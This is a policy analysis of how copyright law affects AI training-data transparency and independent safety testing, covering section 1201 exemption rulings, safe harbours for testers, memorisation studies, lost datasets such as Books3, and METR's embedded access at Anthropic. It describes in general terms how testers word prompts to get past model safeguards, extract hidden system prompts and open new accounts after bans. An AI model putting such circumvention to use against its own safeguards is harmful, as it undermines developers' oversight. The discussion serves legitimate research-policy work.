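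The fall in scores overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new measures, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which got the lowest scores, 14 each. But some companies did disclose less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* noted that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

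If lawsuits were the main cause, scores should have fallen most at the companies that copyright owners had sued. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell. The table compares them with the main defendants Jing named in her essay on small AI companies.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Among the defendants Jing named | Sent the researchers a report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
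| Amazon | −2 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | Yes | No |
| Google | −6 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | −29 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | −37 | No | No |

The four defendants' scores fell by an average of 13.5 points and the other two companies' by 19.5, which doesn't suggest that being sued made these companies more secretive. But six companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. Mistral may have lost points because it sent no report, and a company might have avoided a lawsuit by saying little about its data.

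Since then, EU law has led developers to publish more summaries of their training data, but not to name the websites they crawled.

### Competition and other reasons for secrecy

Developers also hide their data from one another. A rival that knew which sources OpenAI used, in what proportions and how it filtered them could copy the results of years of expensive experiments. OpenAI gave almost no information about GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Programmers had already sued it over its use of their code, and the first authors sued a few months later. Even if OpenAI's lawyers were worried about legal risk, the company would have had little reason to say so in a public paper.

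In one respect, the Index's findings fit competition better than fear of copyright lawsuits as an explanation for secrecy. Companies disclosed as little about computing power as about data, and a copyright owner gains almost nothing from knowing how many chips a developer used. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to judge its model, though it could have done so without naming any books. A company might withhold this figure because a large overlap would make its test scores look less impressive.

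Copyright enforcement looks weak in China, which allows a rough comparison. DeepSeek acknowledged using a shadow library, whereas the source of OpenAI's Books1 and Books2 came out in court. This suggests that liability discourages companies from disclosing their data sources. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored poorly on the Index, so removing most of the legal risk doesn't seem to make a company open about everything else.

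Legal risk does not rule out disclosure either. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the Index's history, even though it is also subject to American copyright law. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand to know what a model contains before they buy it. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency, not pressures on the whole industry.

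The Index doesn't show whether companies withhold information because of liability or competition, because it scores only what they disclose. A researcher could try to distinguish the two by tracking what the same developers disclose about books, which carry a high copyright risk, and about data they own or license, which carries little. If disclosure about books fell sharply after each major lawsuit while disclosure about the other data held steady, liability would be the more likely cause. If both fell together, competition would explain more of the secrecy.

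## How copyright affects outside testing of models

An evaluator who can't see a developer's training data can still test the finished model. Most outsiders do this as customers, by opening an account and sending prompts. To learn how a model could be misused, they have to ask for things its developer has tried to prevent, such as a phishing email or a racist letter to a tenant. Such a test may break the developer's terms of service, and some researchers fear that it also breaks US copyright law.

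### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute bans getting past technical barriers to copyrighted works. Publishers have invoked it against AI crawlers, and AI developers could invoke it against people who test their chatbots. Copyright probably covers some of the programs around a model, such as its user interface and filters, but whether it covers the model itself is unsettled. A developer could argue that a tester who defeats a filter has broken into a protected work, even if she copies almost nothing.

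Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith research on security flaws, but it may not cover tests for bias or other harmful answers. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

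The Register recommended against the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She accepted that the research was valuable and probably fair use. But she thought that section 1201 didn't forbid it in the first place, so an exemption would change nothing. The researchers had named three barriers:

| Barrier | What testers do | Why the Register thought section 1201 didn't apply |
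|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Open a new account after a ban, or use one in ways the terms forbid | Logging in with valid details doesn't bypass a login system, even without permission |
| Limits on the number of requests | Wait between requests | Waiting is a way of obeying the limit |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Word a request so that the model answers | Countless prompts get through, so the safeguard doesn't control access to a work |

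A tester who hacked into the login system would be in a different position, but nobody had asked for permission to do that.

The Register also found too little evidence of harm. According to its final rule (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), the Office recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that one is more likely than not needed. Supporters cited a study in which researchers cut short their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. The Register answered that the suspensions, not fear of a copyright claim, had stopped the researchers. The same team had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

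In a letter to the Copyright Office, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) argued that the many signatures on an open letter about testing showed that legal uncertainty was likely to deter researchers. The Register wanted at least one example of a project abandoned because of section 1201, and found none. She added that an exemption could do harm by implying that any test outside its terms was illegal.

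NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, supported the exemption. It agreed with the Register about accounts and request limits but disagreed about some other safeguards. Many chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from the developer. NTIA thought that a tester who got a model to reveal those instructions could be circumventing a barrier. It also argued that a researcher might accept the risk of breaking a contract but not the heavier penalties under section 1201. If a court counted 10,000 prompts that got past a barrier as separate acts of circumvention, the minimum damages would be $2 million.

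The Register's reading is reassuring, but it doesn't bind a judge, and a cautious university lawyer could still prefer NTIA's. Her argument about cause is harder to answer, because even with an exemption, a researcher would need an account, and the developer could close it.

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which faces opposition. The security research exemption should therefore continue. The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but doesn't say in its overview whether any concerns AI research. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents until February 22, 2027.

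### Safe harbours for good-faith testers

Terms of service affect testers more directly than section 1201 does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies' terms often prohibit safety research, so anyone who does it risks a ban or a lawsuit. Testers have also worried about the federal law against computer hacking. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges under that law for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reported, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

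In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise that people who test a model in good faith will not be penalised for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect people who look for security flaws but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

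A promise not to sue would still let a developer close a tester's account, which is the more common penalty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes protecting testers from both lawsuits and suspensions. Testers would have to follow published rules, report their findings responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. A tester who found that a chatbot would help someone make a poison would be protected if she reported it privately, but not if she posted the recipe online. Developers could make these promises on their websites without waiting for a law.

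Developers have some reason to hesitate to allow outside testing, because they can't easily tell a researcher who sends a dangerous request from a criminal who will later claim to be one. Under the proposal, someone could judge afterwards whether the tester had met the conditions, but by then a criminal would have the answer. Testing also uses the developer's computers. The Register said she would have to consider such costs before authorising uninvited research on other people's servers, because those costs might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

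Companies have since adopted parts of the idea. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, published a standard set of legal protections for good-faith AI testing. These protect a tester only if the system's owner adopts them. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for reports of abuse and safety risks in its products, including problems that don't count as security flaws. A bounty gives testers a reason to look for problems and a way to report them, but the company decides which problems qualify. A safe harbour would also protect someone investigating a problem the company would rather not hear about, such as a model that recites copyrighted novels.

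### Studies of memorised text

Safety researchers study how much training data a model can repeat, partly to find out whether it has memorised their tests. A model that repeats web pages may also reveal people's phone numbers. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover a good deal of training text from ChatGPT, including personal contact details. The researchers warned OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

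A copyright owner can use the same kind of result as evidence that the developer copied her book, and perhaps that the model contains it. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA over German song lyrics relied partly on the general finding that models can store and repeat training data. A study can also help the defence. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that one of Meta's larger Llama models had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that models had not memorised most of the books tested. Such a study could weaken the case of an author whose novel is obscure. Meta used tests of memorisation to defeat the thirteen authors who sued it.

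The Register discussed the two known signs that copyright has made developers hostile to this kind of testing. Reid Southen, a film artist, reported that the image generator Midjourney would produce pictures closely resembling protected works. Midjourney banned him twice and changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. In the New York litigation, OpenAI described the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT as hacking.

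These cases concern people who were looking for copyright infringement, and one of them was suing the developer. They don't show that a developer has turned away someone testing for biological or cyber risks out of concern that the tester might also find memorised copyrighted text. The Register noted that many studies of harmful outputs had run on commercial services without apparent obstruction. The suspensions at Baidu also followed attempts to get round safeguards in general, which a company would want to prevent even if no one could sue it over copyright.

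When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can download the model and test it on their own computers, even if the developer has banned their accounts. This is why so much independent work has used Meta's Llama models. If a court decided that weights containing memorised books are infringing copies, a developer might stop publishing them, and copyright would then do more harm to outside testing than section 1201 has.

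### Datasets that disappeared

Researchers have already lost some training data because of copyright. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, assembled Books3 in 2020 so that people outside large companies could train models on books. In August 2023, the site hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Books3 made up about an eighth of the Pile, a larger dataset whose official download also went offline.

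EleutherAI, the research group that published the Pile, had used it to train a family of 16 models called Pythia. It also released copies of each model saved at many points during training, so that outsiders could study how a model learns. A researcher who wants to find out where a Pythia model picked up a particular sentence needs its training text, including the books. Unofficial copies of that text still circulate, but a university may forbid its staff to use them. A company that downloaded Books3 before the removal might face a lawsuit, but it has already benefited from the books.

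The loss matters to safety because outsiders find problems in open data that its owners have missed. In December 2023, LAION withdrew its image dataset after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it, and the following August it published a cleaned version. That withdrawal was unrelated to copyright and led to a better dataset. The complaint against Books3 did not lead to an improved dataset of the same books, because the authors objected to the copying itself.

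Lawsuits can also stop researchers from publishing new work. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, wrote in June 2025 that researchers at some companies had said lawsuits kept them from releasing studies that relied heavily on training data. The Common Pile is a dataset that outsiders can share safely, but it contains hardly any recent novels or newspapers, so they can't use it to learn much about how a model handles them.

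### Archives and academic crawlers

Website owners who block AI crawlers sometimes block libraries as well. In August 2025, Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Nieman Lab reported in January 2026 that The New York Times was blocking the archive too.

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone planted poisoned web pages in 2024 and took them down a year later. If the developer won't show her its copy of the pages, she needs an archive to see what they contained. A network-level block can keep out both the archive and a doctoral student's crawler, even if the website's owner only meant to stop AI companies.

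Copyright is only part of the reason for these blocks. Crawlers raise website owners' server costs, and some sites, such as Reddit, want to sell access. A ruling that all training was fair use might lead to more blocking, since owners would have no other way to make developers pay.

### The research exceptions that remain

To check a model for memorised novels, an evaluator needs the novels in a form that software can search. An exemption from section 1201 allows American university researchers to break the digital locks on e-books and films for this kind of computer analysis, and it should continue after 2027. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the researchers must obtain the works legally and keep the copies secure.

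The Office widened this exemption in 2024. A university that has built a collection can now give researchers at other non-profit universities secure access to it, so they don't have to build their own. It can't send them a copy, because the Register thought that passing copies between institutions would create too great a risk of piracy. Supporters had said that both institutions would be responsible for protecting the copies, but hadn't explained how anyone would ensure this.

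Letters that researchers sent to the Office also suggest that breaking the locks is a small part of the expense. A researcher at Bowdoin College spent only $6,500 of a $100,000 grant buying DVDs and removing their protection, and most of the rest paying people to prepare a collection of film clips. Sharing finished collections could therefore help researchers more than permission to break the locks.

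The exemption doesn't cover an independent evaluator that isn't a university, even a non-profit one. Such an evaluator could buy printed books and scan them, but it would have to rely on fair use. At about $15 each, a thousand novels would cost $15,000, which a well-funded evaluator could afford.

The European exception for scientific research, which copyright owners can't opt out of, also covers museums, libraries and research bodies outside universities, such as LAION. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system, in which academics can do things that companies can't. An academic team with lawful access to a newspaper's articles could analyse them even if the newspaper had refused all AI training. A consulting firm that audits models for a fee would probably have to respect the refusal.

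None of these exceptions would make Books3 publicly downloadable again. They protect copying inside research institutions, but they don't give anyone a right to see a developer's data or keep an account on its service.

### METR's access to Anthropic

A developer can solve most of these problems by inviting an evaluator in. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine that material and publish their conclusions.

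METR published its first results three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

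METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check how METR weighed it. This matters because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

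The arrangement still let METR disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Unlike a copyright plaintiff, METR couldn't force the company to hand over documents, but it could investigate danger directly and report within weeks.

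Anthropic gave a competitive reason for the redactions and did not mention copyright. This is only weak evidence about whether copyright limits evaluators, because METR was studying the pace of research and had little need to ask whose books were in the training data. Letting an evaluator search that data for hazardous papers would pose a greater copyright risk, because she might find pirated books and an author's lawyer could then subpoena her notes.

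*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests including a safe harbour and a procedure for responding to legal demands for information in the agreement between developer and evaluator. These terms would make the agreement slower and more expensive to negotiate, and they couldn't guarantee secrecy because a private contract doesn't override a court order. A developer that feared copyright claims might let the evaluator run searches on the developer's computers and take away only the results.

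### How much access copyright takes away

If Congress made all AI training lawful and free of licence fees, someone could put Books3 back online, and companies would have less reason to hide which books they had used or to object to tests for memorised text. Researchers who study how training data shapes a model would gain a lot.

Evaluators who test closed models for dangerous abilities would notice much less change. Developers could still suspend their accounts, and Anthropic would still want to keep its research methods from rivals. Section 1201 would also remain, because it would protect the developer's software, not the books in the training data. However, nobody has shown that it has stopped a safety test.

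Copyright therefore probably causes most of the loss of shared books but only a small part of the difficulty of testing frontier models, because access to those models depends mainly on developers' permission. A safe harbour against account suspensions would help more than a copyright exemption. Even then, evaluators who wanted to see inside a company would need an agreement like METR's.
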